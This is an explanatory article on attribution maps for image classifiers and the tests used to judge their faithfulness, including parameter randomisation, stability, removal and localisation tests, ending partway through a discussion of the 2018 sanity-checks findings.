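# Tests of faithfulness for attribution methods: sensitivity to model, data and input changes, and localisation of concise object regions

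## Attribution maps and what it means for one to be faithful

An attribution method gives each feature of a model's input a score for its part in the model's output. For an image, the features are usually pixels, and the scores, shown as a picture, make up an attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) lists uses that range from debugging models to studying how a molecule's structure affects its activity.

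All these uses assume that the map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model used to reach its output. Researchers can rarely check this directly, so they rely on indirect tests. In some tests, they change the model, its training data or the input and observe the effect. In others, they compare the map with a region of the image, such as an object's outline.

### From a photograph to a map

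Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use a photograph of a cat and a dog that will serve as an illustration here. An image classifier receives the photograph as a long list of pixel values, $x$, and computes a number $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$ it can recognise. This number is the class score, or logit. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score. A last step, the softmax, usually turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

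$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Most attribution methods explain the score rather than the probability. The probability of "cat" can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) give this reason for using the score in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, for the related task of generating an image that typifies a class.

Each map is for one image and one class. The cat-and-dog photograph has one map for "tiger cat" and another for "boxer", and if the classifier tells the animals apart by their bodies, the two maps should highlight different parts of the picture.

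### The methods that recur

The gradient is the oldest and simplest of the methods in common use:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

The gradient of the class score measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed by a tiny amount. Simonyan and colleagues motivate its use with a linear model, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, where the size of each weight in $w$ shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image it behaves approximately like a linear function whose weights are the gradient. A colour pixel has three values, so they keep the largest absolute value among its three gradients.

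The gradient can be zero even when an input affects the output, a problem called saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with a network that has one input and one rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network computes $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, although raising $x$ from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

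Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, $x \odot \partial S_c/\partial x$, where $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. In a linear model, the product $w_i x_i$ is what pixel $i$ adds to the score. But Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if black has the value 0, a black ball on a white background can never show up in the map, however much the classifier depends on it. The method also doesn't fix the example above, because an input of 2 times a gradient of zero is still zero.

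Integrated Gradients does cure it. Sundararajan and colleagues choose a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of evidence, typically an all-black image, and add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-input network, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions sum to the change in output, $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness.

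SmoothGrad addresses a different complaint, that gradient maps look like scattered specks. Smilkov and colleagues add random noise to the image $n$ times and average the resulting maps:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} E(x + g_j), \qquad g_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

They argue that the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that a person cannot tell apart, so a local average is more meaningful than the gradient at a single point. By looking at the maps, they chose noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range and 50 samples, beyond which they saw little change.

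Guided Backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, alters the computation of the gradient itself. To obtain a gradient, software passes a signal backwards through the network, layer by layer. At each ReLU the signal normally survives only if the unit was active for this image. Guided Backpropagation adds the condition that the signal must itself be positive:

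$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[f^{l} > 0]\;R^{l+1}$$

Here $f^l$ is the unit's activation, $R^{l+1}$ is the signal from the layer above, and each bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The maps are crisp, but Springenberg and colleagues state that the result is not a true gradient. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds that the method cannot identify evidence against a class because it discards negative signals during the backward pass.

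Grad-CAM works with larger units than pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and each filter $k$ produces a grid of activations $A^k$, called a feature map. Selvaraju and colleagues take the last such layer, average the gradient of the class score over each grid of $Z$ cells to obtain a weight, and add up the weighted grids:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

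In the VGG network, the grid is 14 × 14, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. In the cat-and-dog photograph, the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and leaves out the dog, but it is too coarse to show which part of the cat contributed to the classification. Guided Backpropagation shows fine detail but gives nearly the same map for both animals. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies it by the Guided Backpropagation map, which highlights the cat's stripes, ears and eyes.

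Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output as a quantity to share out. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, begin with the whole score at the output and hand it down one layer at a time, keeping the total constant. Unit $k$ passes its relevance $R_k$ to the units $i$ below it in proportion to what each contributed, which is its activation $a_i$ times the connecting weight $w_{ik}$:

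$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k$$

Positive relevance at a pixel means evidence for the class, and negative relevance means evidence against it. The shares become very large when the denominator is close to zero, so a common variant, the ε-rule, adds a small number of the same sign to the denominator. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) notes that the ε-rule is equivalent to gradient times input for networks that contain only ReLUs and have no constant terms. Methods derived in quite different ways can therefore produce the same map.

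LIME needs no access to the inside of the network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut the image into patches of similar pixels (super-pixels), grey out random selections of them, and run the classifier on each altered image $z$. They then fit a simple model $g$ that predicts the classifier's output $f(z)$ from a list $z'$ of ones and zeros recording which patches remain:

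$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ gives more influence to altered images that are close to the original, and the penalty $\Omega$ limits the number of patches in the explanation. The fitted weight of each patch is its attribution. Deng and colleagues class LIME with the surrogate methods because it fits a simple model, but its evidence comes from perturbation, which means altering the input and recording the output.

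### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Earlier work often conflated the two. The paper is about language models, but the distinction applies equally to images.

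*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) gives an example. Suppose that polar bears are the only class in a dataset whose photographs contain snow. A classifier can then label every polar bear correctly by detecting snow and ignoring the bear. A map that highlights the snow is faithful to this classifier, even though it looks wrong. An unfaithful map that highlights the bear is more dangerous, because it looks right and could lead someone to approve a classifier that will fail on polar bears photographed without snow, such as in a zoo.

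Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a classifier with this kind of fault. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations, three still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The researchers knew the maps were faithful because they had planted the fault, but the students could not have known this from the maps alone.

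Accidental cases occur too. Bach and colleagues found that blue sky seemed to count towards the class "aeroplane" in an older type of classifier. Participants in the image-recognition contest that supplied the data had already suspected this.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust the odd-looking explanations and make better decisions, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Better performance by users therefore shows only that the explanations are more plausible when the model is right.

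They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is much simpler than the model, so it must lose information, and a thorough enough search will always find an input on which the two disagree. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of inputs. This seems right, and it means that a single counterexample in a test shows only that a method is not perfectly faithful, a standard hardly any method could meet.

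### Why there is usually no answer key

We cannot test a deep network's attribution map by comparing it with the correct one, because nobody has the correct one. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to judge the explanation, they would not need it. For the same reason, people cannot label in advance the pixels a correct map would highlight. They can label where a bear is in an image, but that records their own view of what the model ought to use.

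Mathematics does not settle the matter either. Wang and colleagues observe that a map has as many unknown scores as the input has features, while the model gives only one output to explain. Completeness adds one equation, so a map for an image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 unknowns and one constraint, which infinitely many maps satisfy.

In practice the methods disagree. Deng and colleagues show nine very different maps for one photograph of a bird. They infer that some of the methods must be unfaithful, assuming that only one faithful attribution exists. That assumption is open to doubt, because two different attributions can both be correct. In a linear model, the gradient $w_i$ measures how the output responds to a small change in a pixel, while gradient times input, $w_i x_i$, measures how much that pixel added to the output. Some of the disagreement between maps arises because the methods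 measure different things, but we can't tell how much by looking at the maps.

Inspecting an attribution map also doesn't show why it looks odd. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which Integrated Gradients also marks the leaf. The network may have used the leaf as context, or the method may have misplaced the attribution. Deleting the leaf and measuring the change in score doesn't settle the question, because the edited photograph falls outside the training distribution and the score may drop for that reason alone. They report that no empirical test they could think of could tell whether an error came from the network, the attribution method or the edited input. The specks in gradient maps are similarly hard to interpret, since Smilkov and colleagues allow that the scattered pixels may in fact be central to the network's decision.

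In some cases, the correct attribution is known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two kinds of simple classifier on product reviews, restricting each to at most ten words for any one review. The words that mattered to each classifier were known, and LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of them on average. This check was possible only because the models were simple enough to interpret without LIME, and success on them does not guarantee success on a deep network.

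Looking convincing does not make a map faithful. Adebayo and colleagues found methods whose maps hardly change when random numbers replace the model's weights.

### Measuring how alike two maps are

Findings like that one require a measure of how much a map has changed. Adebayo and colleagues use four such measures, and later papers have continued to use them.

Spearman rank correlation ranks the $n$ pixels of each map from lowest score to highest and compares the ranks. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pixel $i$, and no scores are tied, then

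$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and about 0 for unrelated orders. Researchers compute it on either the signed scores or their absolute values, and the choice can reverse the conclusion. If every sign in a map is flipped, all evidence for the class becomes evidence against it. The correlation between the original and flipped maps is −1 on the signed scores but 1 on the absolute values. Smilkov and colleagues found signs informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black, but preferred absolute values for ordinary photographs, because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one produce gradients of opposite sign for the same object.

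The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows at the same position in maps $A$ and $B$ and averages the results. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, write it as

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A,B) = \frac{k_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{k_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\cdot\frac{k_2 + 2\,v_{AB}}{k_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

where $m$ is the mean of a window, $v$ its variance, $v_{AB}$ the covariance of the two windows, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the range of the scores. The first fraction compares overall level and the second compares pattern. Identical windows give 1. Where the patterns are unrelated the covariance is zero, and the second fraction shrinks towards zero as the variances grow. A map of pure noise therefore has a low SSIM with almost anything.

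The fourth measure compares the outlines in two maps using a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) for each. A HOG divides a map into cells, here of 16 × 16 pixels, and records the direction and strength of brightness changes in each cell. "Gradient" here refers to these brightness changes, not to the gradient of the class score. The measure is the Pearson correlation between the two maps' histograms, and it stays high when edges stay in place even if individual scores change.

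To establish what counts as a low value, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. The averages were −0.0005 for Spearman correlation with signs, 0.0003 for Spearman without signs, 0.0003 for SSIM and −0.0016 for HOG. The largest value was a HOG correlation of 0.078, between two maps of uniform noise. Zero is therefore a reasonable baseline for maps that have nothing in common. Two maps of the same photograph can score higher whatever the model has learned, because a method that multiplies by the input copies some of the photograph into both.

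## How faithfulness tests are classified

It helps to sort faithfulness tests by what researchers alter, because SSIM and the other similarity measures show how much a map has changed but not whether it should have. A map should change when researchers replace the model's weights with random numbers, but it should stay much the same when they add a little noise to a photograph and the classifier responds as before.

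| What researchers change | Test | What they compare | What a good method should do | What a failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Parameter randomisation test | Maps from the trained model and from the same model with random weights | Give a different map | The map depends little on what the model learned |
| Training labels | Label randomisation test | Maps from a model trained on true labels and from one trained on shuffled labels | Give a different map | The map does not reflect the learned link between images and labels |
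| Training images | Retraining test | Accuracy of a new model trained without the top-ranked pixels and of one trained without randomly chosen pixels | Rank highest the pixels whose loss costs most accuracy | The ranking is no more informative than chance |
| Input, trivially | Stability test | Maps of the original and the altered image | Give nearly the same map | The map varies with details that hardly affect the output |
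| Input, by removing features | Removal test | The model's output before and after | Rank highest the features whose removal changes the output most | The top-ranked features mattered little, or the altered image confused the model |
| Nothing | Localisation test | The map and a reference region | Place attribution inside the region, if the model uses that region | The map is wrong, or the model uses something else |

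The retraining test is hard to place in the table because it changes both the training images and the model. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) point out in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* that such a test no longer evaluates whether the map is correct about the original model.

Researchers can also keep the model and the image fixed and compute the map for another class. The two maps should differ, a property that Nauta and colleagues call target sensitivity.

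### Rejecting a method and matching a reference

A parameter randomisation test checks a necessary condition for faithfulness, which is that a map reflecting what the model learned should change when the learned parameters are randomised. If the map stays the same, that counts against the method. Passing the test is much weaker evidence, because the map may change for reasons unrelated to the model. For example, a method that generated a new random map each time would pass, even though its maps contain no information about the model.

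Nauta and colleagues describe passing the weight-randomisation test as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They recommend repeating the test with several sets of random weights, in case two maps are similar by chance. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say the same of the label-randomisation test, noting that a method can pass both and still be uninformative. Failing the weight-randomisation test also needs careful interpretation, because Binder and colleagues argue that a faithful map should change only partly when the upper layers are randomised.

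A localisation test instead assumes that the model relies on evidence inside a reference region, and scores how well the attribution map agrees with that region. Rao, Böhle and Schiele note in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that tests using bounding boxes assume the model relies only on information within the box, although neural networks are known to use context as well.

Without the premise, both high and low scores have more than one possible explanation. A low score may be due to either the classifier or the method, as with the leaf in the butterfly photograph. For a high score, *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photograph that a classifier correctly labels "bird". If the map highlights the bird, the classifier may have used the bird, or it may have used something else that the map missed.

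A removal test relies on a different premise, which is that the model treats an image with missing pixels much as it treats an ordinary image. Binder and colleagues regard removal and parameter randomisation as complementary, because removal gradually corrupts the data and randomisation gradually corrupts the model. Both create implausible test conditions, either damaged images or a partly random network. A localisation test avoids this problem by keeping the trained model and the natural photograph intact. However, it makes no new measurement of the model, so its evidence about faithfulness comes entirely from its premise.

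### Three meanings of "sensitivity"

The word "sensitivity" has different meanings in this literature, and they can seem to conflict. In a parameter randomisation test, it means that the map changes when the model's weights change, and more sensitivity is better, at least up to a point. In a stability test, it means that the map changes when the input changes trivially, so less sensitivity is better. Nauta and colleagues note that authors use "stability", "sensitivity" and "robustness" for this second property.

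Sarpong and Commey give the usual formula for the second meaning, which Yeh and colleagues proposed under the name max-sensitivity. If $\phi(x)$ is the map for image $x$, then

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\lVert y-x\rVert \le r}\;\lVert \phi(y)-\phi(x)\rVert$$

Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution map when the image moves a distance of at most $r$. A low value is desirable only if the model's output also stays the same. If a small change to the image changes the output, a faithful map should change too. Nauta and colleagues therefore advise checking the output before comparing the maps.

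The third meaning is that the map should predict how the output responds when features change or disappear. Yeh and colleagues measure failure to do so with a quantity called infidelity:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(x)=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top\phi(x) - \big(S_c(x)-S_c(x-I)\big)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is a random list of amounts to subtract from the pixels. The product $I^\top\phi(x)$ is the map's predicted fall in the class score, and $S_c(x)-S_c(x-I)$ is the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two. The formula suits maps like the gradient, whose scores are effects per unit of change. For maps whose scores are whole contributions, such as gradient times input, researchers can instead sum the scores of the removed pixels and compare the total with the fall in the output.

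One map can meet all three requirements. For example, the gradient map of a linear model, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, is $w$ for every image.

- Replacing the weights with random numbers replaces $w$, so the map changes.
- Moving the image leaves $w$ as it was, so max-sensitivity is zero.
- Subtracting $I$ lowers the score by exactly $I^\top w$, so infidelity is zero.

Other maps pass only one of the three tests. A picture that is the same for every model and image is perfectly stable, but it does not respond to new weights or predict the output. Fresh random noise changes whenever the weights change, but it fails the other two tests. A map that does well on one kind of "sensitivity" may therefore do badly on another.

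In a deep network, a map that predicts changes in the output well may not be stable, because the gradient can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical. An unstable map may then accurately describe an erratic function. Sarpong and Commey report that Yeh and colleagues partly reconciled stability with prediction by showing that averaging a map over nearby images lowers its max-sensitivity and, under certain conditions, does not worsen its infidelity. In Sarpong and Commey's view, the remaining tension is between describing the model at one exact point and describing it over a neighbourhood.

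Sundararajan and colleagues use "sensitivity" for two axioms, which Sarpong and Commey label sensitivity-(a) and sensitivity-(b). The first requires that if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and the model's outputs for them differ, that feature receives a non-zero attribution. The second requires a zero attribution for any feature on which the model does not depend. Saturation makes the gradient violate sensitivity-(a), as in the one-input network of the previous section. Both axioms belong with the third meaning because they concern the link between a feature and the output, but a proof can show whether a method satisfies them without an experiment.

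Dembinsky and colleagues list one group of tests in which the map should change after researchers randomise the model's weights, and another in which it should remain stable under small, carefully chosen changes to the weights. These demands are easier to reconcile if we consider the model's output, because the second group allows only changes that keep the predictions nearly the same. As a first approximation, then, a map should change only when the model's behaviour changes. This rule fails when two models give identical predictions for different reasons, because a faithful method should then give them different maps.

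### How published classifications differ

Published classifications of these tests differ. Rao and colleagues use three headings: sanity checks, localisation and perturbation. Binder and colleagues use five: complexity, robustness, localisation, faithfulness and randomisation. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 361 papers published at twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 and sorted the tests under twelve properties of a good explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues drew on 362 publications, merged their tests into 41 groups and assigned each group to one or more of seven properties.

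The other two classifications are narrower. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) covers image classifiers and uses four properties: understandability, fidelity, continuity and efficiency. Sarpong and Commey cover only attribution methods and list what each test measures, what it requires and its main limitation.

The table shows where each classification places five kinds of test. A dash marks a test that the classification does not name.

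| Classification | Parameter randomisation | Label randomisation | Stability | Removal | Localisation against annotated objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Sanity check | – | – | Perturbation | Localisation |
| Binder and colleagues | Randomisation | – | Robustness | Faithfulness | Localisation |
| Nauta and colleagues | Correctness | Contrastivity | Continuity | Correctness, completeness, compactness | Coherence |
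| Dembinsky and colleagues | Fidelity | Fidelity | Continuity | Fidelity | Plausibility |
| Wan and colleagues | – | – | Localisation metric for continuity | Localisation metric for fidelity | Localisation metric for fidelity |
| Sarpong and Commey | Sanity check | Sanity check | Stability | Faithfulness | Localisation, mixing plausibility with faithfulness |

Much of the disagreement arises because some headings name a procedure, such as "perturbation", and others name a quality, such as "correctness". Dembinsky and colleagues note this mixture in Quantus, a software library of evaluation tests whose categories include faithfulness and robustness alongside localisation and randomisation. Binder and colleagues also mix the two in their five headings. They reserve "faithfulness" for removal tests, so a method can rank high for faithfulness by their definition and still do badly under randomisation.

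One procedure can also measure several qualities. Nauta and colleagues take three from a single removal test, in which researchers delete features in order of attribution and plot the output:

- Correctness: deleting the top-ranked features lowers the output more than deleting random ones.
- Completeness: deleting all the features that the map marks as important changes the model's decision.
- Compactness: only a few features have to go before the decision changes.

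A map that marks only one relevant pixel could be correct but incomplete. Marking the whole image makes the map complete, but the scores for individual pixels are then probably wrong.

Nauta and colleagues classify the two randomisation tests separately, despite their apparent similarity. They place parameter randomisation under correctness, their term for faithfulness. They place label randomisation under contrastivity, the ability of an explanation to distinguish one target from another, because shuffling the labels gives the model a different function to learn. This separation has some basis, since label randomisation requires no access to the weights. But a map that only traces the edges in a photograph fails both tests because it does not depend on what the model learned. Dembinsky and colleagues put both tests under fidelity, which seems the better choice for attribution maps.

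Their own grouping, however, oddly combines tests with opposite pass criteria. A method passes parameter randomisation if its map changes. The same group includes a test that adds a constant to the input and adjusts the first layer's biases to cancel it. This leaves the model's internal computations and output the same, so a method passes only if its map also stays the same. Averaging the similarity scores across the whole group would therefore give a meaningless number.

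Wan and colleagues use "localisation" in an unusually wide sense. They divide explanations into those that point to places in an image and those that use concepts or words, and they count any test of the first kind as a localisation metric. This includes max-sensitivity and two removal tests, deletion and insertion, which blank out or restore pixels in order of attribution. None of these three tests compares the attribution map with an object. A claim that a method "localises well" could therefore mean that its map covers the annotated object or that deleting its top pixels lowers the model's confidence.

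Dembinsky and colleagues also sort tests by how far researchers intervene, in a scheme close to the first table above. Their five levels are, in order, inspecting the explanation alone, observing the model, altering the input, altering the model, and requiring a specially prepared dataset or model. They put localisation at the last level because it needs an annotated or artificial dataset, even though nobody alters anything during the test. They conclude from this ordering that tests at the first three levels can judge a particular explanation in its original setting, whereas tests at the last two judge the method more generally. For example, passing a parameter randomisation test is evidence in favour of Grad-CAM as a method, but it does not show that the Grad-CAM map of any one photograph is faithful.

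Almost every scheme has a different name for concision. Binder and colleagues call it complexity, Nauta and colleagues call it compactness, Dembinsky and colleagues call it parsimony, and Wan and colleagues include it in understandability. All four separate it from faithfulness. This is sensible because a small region can hold most of the evidence or leave much of it out. Wan and colleagues compared twelve Grad-CAM-type methods on photographs of birds, measuring concision as the share of pixels above a threshold. Finer-CAM marked 10 per cent of the pixels and Grad-CAM 23 per cent, but blanking out the most important pixels lowered the model's confidence by similar amounts, 0.166 and 0.177. KPCA-CAM marked only 13 per cent, and confidence fell by less, 0.127.

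### Whether localisation measures faithfulness

The sharpest disagreement is over localisation tests that use human-annotated objects. Nauta and colleagues classify them as tests of coherence, meaning agreement with prior knowledge and beliefs, and state that they do not evaluate correctness. Their example is Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf-and-husky classifier, for which a faithful map would score badly against the animal's outline. Sarpong and Commey describe the opposite error, in which a map can overlap perfectly with the annotated object while the model relies on something outside it.

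Wan and colleagues, by contrast, count two common localisation tests, the pointing game and intersection over union, as measures of fidelity. The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the reference region, and intersection over union measures the overlap between two regions. Wan and colleagues define localisation metrics as measuring how accurately an explanation identifies the regions responsible for a prediction, but an annotated outline shows only where the object is. In their comparison on bird photographs, they measured fidelity by deleting pixels, although the dataset includes annotations of the birds' parts.

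A better defence starts from the model's accuracy. If a classifier recognises birds in thousands of varied photographs, it probably uses the birds. Dembinsky and colleagues identify the central assumption of such tests as the idea that accurate predictions imply that the model reasons as intended. Even if this assumption sometimes fails, a comparison between methods may still be fair, because they all explain the same classifier.

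A classifier's accuracy does not establish that localisation tests measure faithfulness. If the classifier relies on the background, these tests penalise a faithful method but not one that always highlights the most prominent object, so the ranking shifts towards methods that ignore the classifier. Dembinsky and colleagues also warn that trivial baselines can do well on these tests, such as a map that marks the centre of the image, where photographers tend to put their subject. The argument from accuracy is somewhat persuasive for a well-studied classifier on varied images, but it has to be justified separately for each model and dataset.

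The dispute is easier to resolve if we ask where the reference region comes from. Dembinsky and colleagues treat agreement with human annotation as evidence of plausibility, and agreement with a synthetic dataset as evidence of fidelity if the data were generated so that each label has only one valid reason. Nauta and colleagues make a similar distinction. They cite artificial images of flowers in which only the colour of one part separates the classes, and they ask researchers to confirm that the model has learned the intended rule, for example by reporting nearly perfect accuracy. The distinction matters because these tests are common. Dembinsky and colleagues found 119 papers that introduced some version of a comparison with a reference, 69 with human annotation and 50 with synthetic data, compared with five papers for parameter randomisation and two for label randomisation.

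Rao and colleagues go further and control the model as well as the image. They place several photographs in a grid and disconnect parts of the network, so that only one photograph can influence a given class score. Any attribution that falls on the other photographs is certainly wrong. They describe the test as a combination of localisation and sanity check, and it does share the logic of a randomisation test, since any map that fails it is unfaithful. The guarantee covers only the photographs that cannot affect the score, so the test does not show which pixels the classifier used within the connected photograph.

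## Randomising the model's parameters

A faithful map should change when random numbers replace the model's weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* that several attribution methods still gave similar maps for trained and untrained networks. Later that year they expanded this short workshop paper into *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, partly to answer criticism of how they had measured similarity.

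### The procedure

The test needs a trained network and some images. Researchers compute a map for each image, replace some or all of the weights, and compute the map again with the same attribution method. They then compare the two maps by eye and with measures such as rank correlation and SSIM. Adebayo and colleagues replace the weights in three ways:

- **Complete randomisation** replaces every weight in the network at once.
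- **Cascading randomisation** begins at the output layer and moves down towards the input. Each layer stays random once its turn has come, so the final step amounts to complete randomisation.
- **Independent randomisation** replaces the weights of one layer and keeps the trained weights everywhere else, then repeats this for each of the other layers.

In a three-layer network, the cascading version randomises layer 3, then layers 3 and 2, then all three. The independent version randomises each layer on its own. Cascading randomisation shows how much of the network researchers must randomise before the map changes, while independent randomisation shows which layers the map depends on. Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, prefer the independent version for this reason. They argue that if a map does not depend on a layer that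 matters to the prediction, it cannot faithfully explain how the model reached its output.

Adebayo and colleagues drew the new weights from a normal distribution with the extreme values cut off. They repeated the test with a uniform distribution and got the same results.

### What the 2018 experiments found

The largest network in the main experiments was Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The correct label was among its five highest-ranked predictions for 93.9 per cent of the test photographs. Inception v3 consists of blocks that each contain filters of several sizes, so Adebayo and colleagues randomised it block by block, in 17 steps.

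They also trained two kinds of small network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing in the same format). One was a convolutional network with two convolutional layers, which classified 99.2 per cent of the MNIST test digits correctly. The other was fully connected, meaning every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below, and classified 98.7 per cent correctly.

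| Method | Map under cascading randomisation | Verdict in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes substantially | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Pass |
| Guided Backpropagation | Barely changes | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Barely changes | Fail |
| Gradient times input | Keeps the object's outline, but the signs change | Unclear |
| Integrated Gradients | Keeps the object's outline, but the signs change | Unclear |

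Independent randomisation gave similar results. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same whichever layer was randomised, and the maps from gradient times input and Integrated Gradients still showed the shapes in the photograph. The two guided methods are expected to behave alike, because Guided Grad-CAM takes its fine detail from Guided Backpropagation.

Grad-CAM passed less clearly than it appears from the table. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed close to that of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which had the highest SSIM of all the methods. By SSIM alone, Grad-CAM would have looked no better than these two methods, which failed.

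### A bug in the original code

The paper's main text states that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM "show no change regardless of model degradation". This claim was too strong. Sriram and Conati report that the original implementation of both methods was flawed, citing *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019), to which Adebayo had referred them. *When Explanations Lie* confirms in a footnote that a bug affected the published maps for both methods.

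Adebayo and colleagues have since published a correction alongside their code. Guided Backpropagation's maps still do not depend on the weights of the higher layers, but randomising the lower layers distorts the maps. However, the map from a completely random network looks very much like the input image, and the researchers maintain that their overall findings stand.

One of the paper's most striking examples now looks doubtful. It shows two Guided Backpropagation maps of an X-ray, one from a network trained to estimate children's ages from their bones and one from the same network with entirely random weights. Adebayo and colleagues described the maps as virtually indistinguishable. But complete randomisation includes the lower layers, which do affect the map according to the correction.

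Later experiments support the corrected version of the finding. Binder and colleagues randomised networks from the top down and averaged the results over 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Guided Backpropagation again changed less than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Sriram and Conati tested five networks with independent randomisation, using 900 photographs. The two guided methods were the least sensitive on VGG16, ResNet18 and ResNet50, but they responded more on MobileNetV2 and on Inception v3, the network in the original experiment. Every method passed Sriram and Conati's test, but their criterion counted even a very small change as a pass.

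The corrected finding is still damaging, because the upper layers of a classifier turn visual features into a decision between classes. A map that does not depend on those layers cannot show why the network chose "tiger cat" over "boxer". At best, it can show which features the lower layers detected.

### Maps that resemble edge detection

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no classifier and no training data, so its output cannot explain a classifier's decision. Adebayo and colleagues found that this output looks strikingly similar to some attribution maps. Guided Backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most similar to it, as measured by SSIM, and their maps also changed least under randomisation.

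They also blanked out everything in a photograph except its edges and recomputed the maps. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked much the same as before. A person who expects the classifier to have used a bird will tend to take the bird's outline in the map as confirmation.

To see where the edges come from, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a very small network. It slides one filter of 3 × 3 weights over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results:

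$$l(x) = \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{ReLU}\big((w * x)_{ij}\big)$$

Here $w * x$ is the filtered image. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 where it is not. The gradient for a pixel away from the border is then

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

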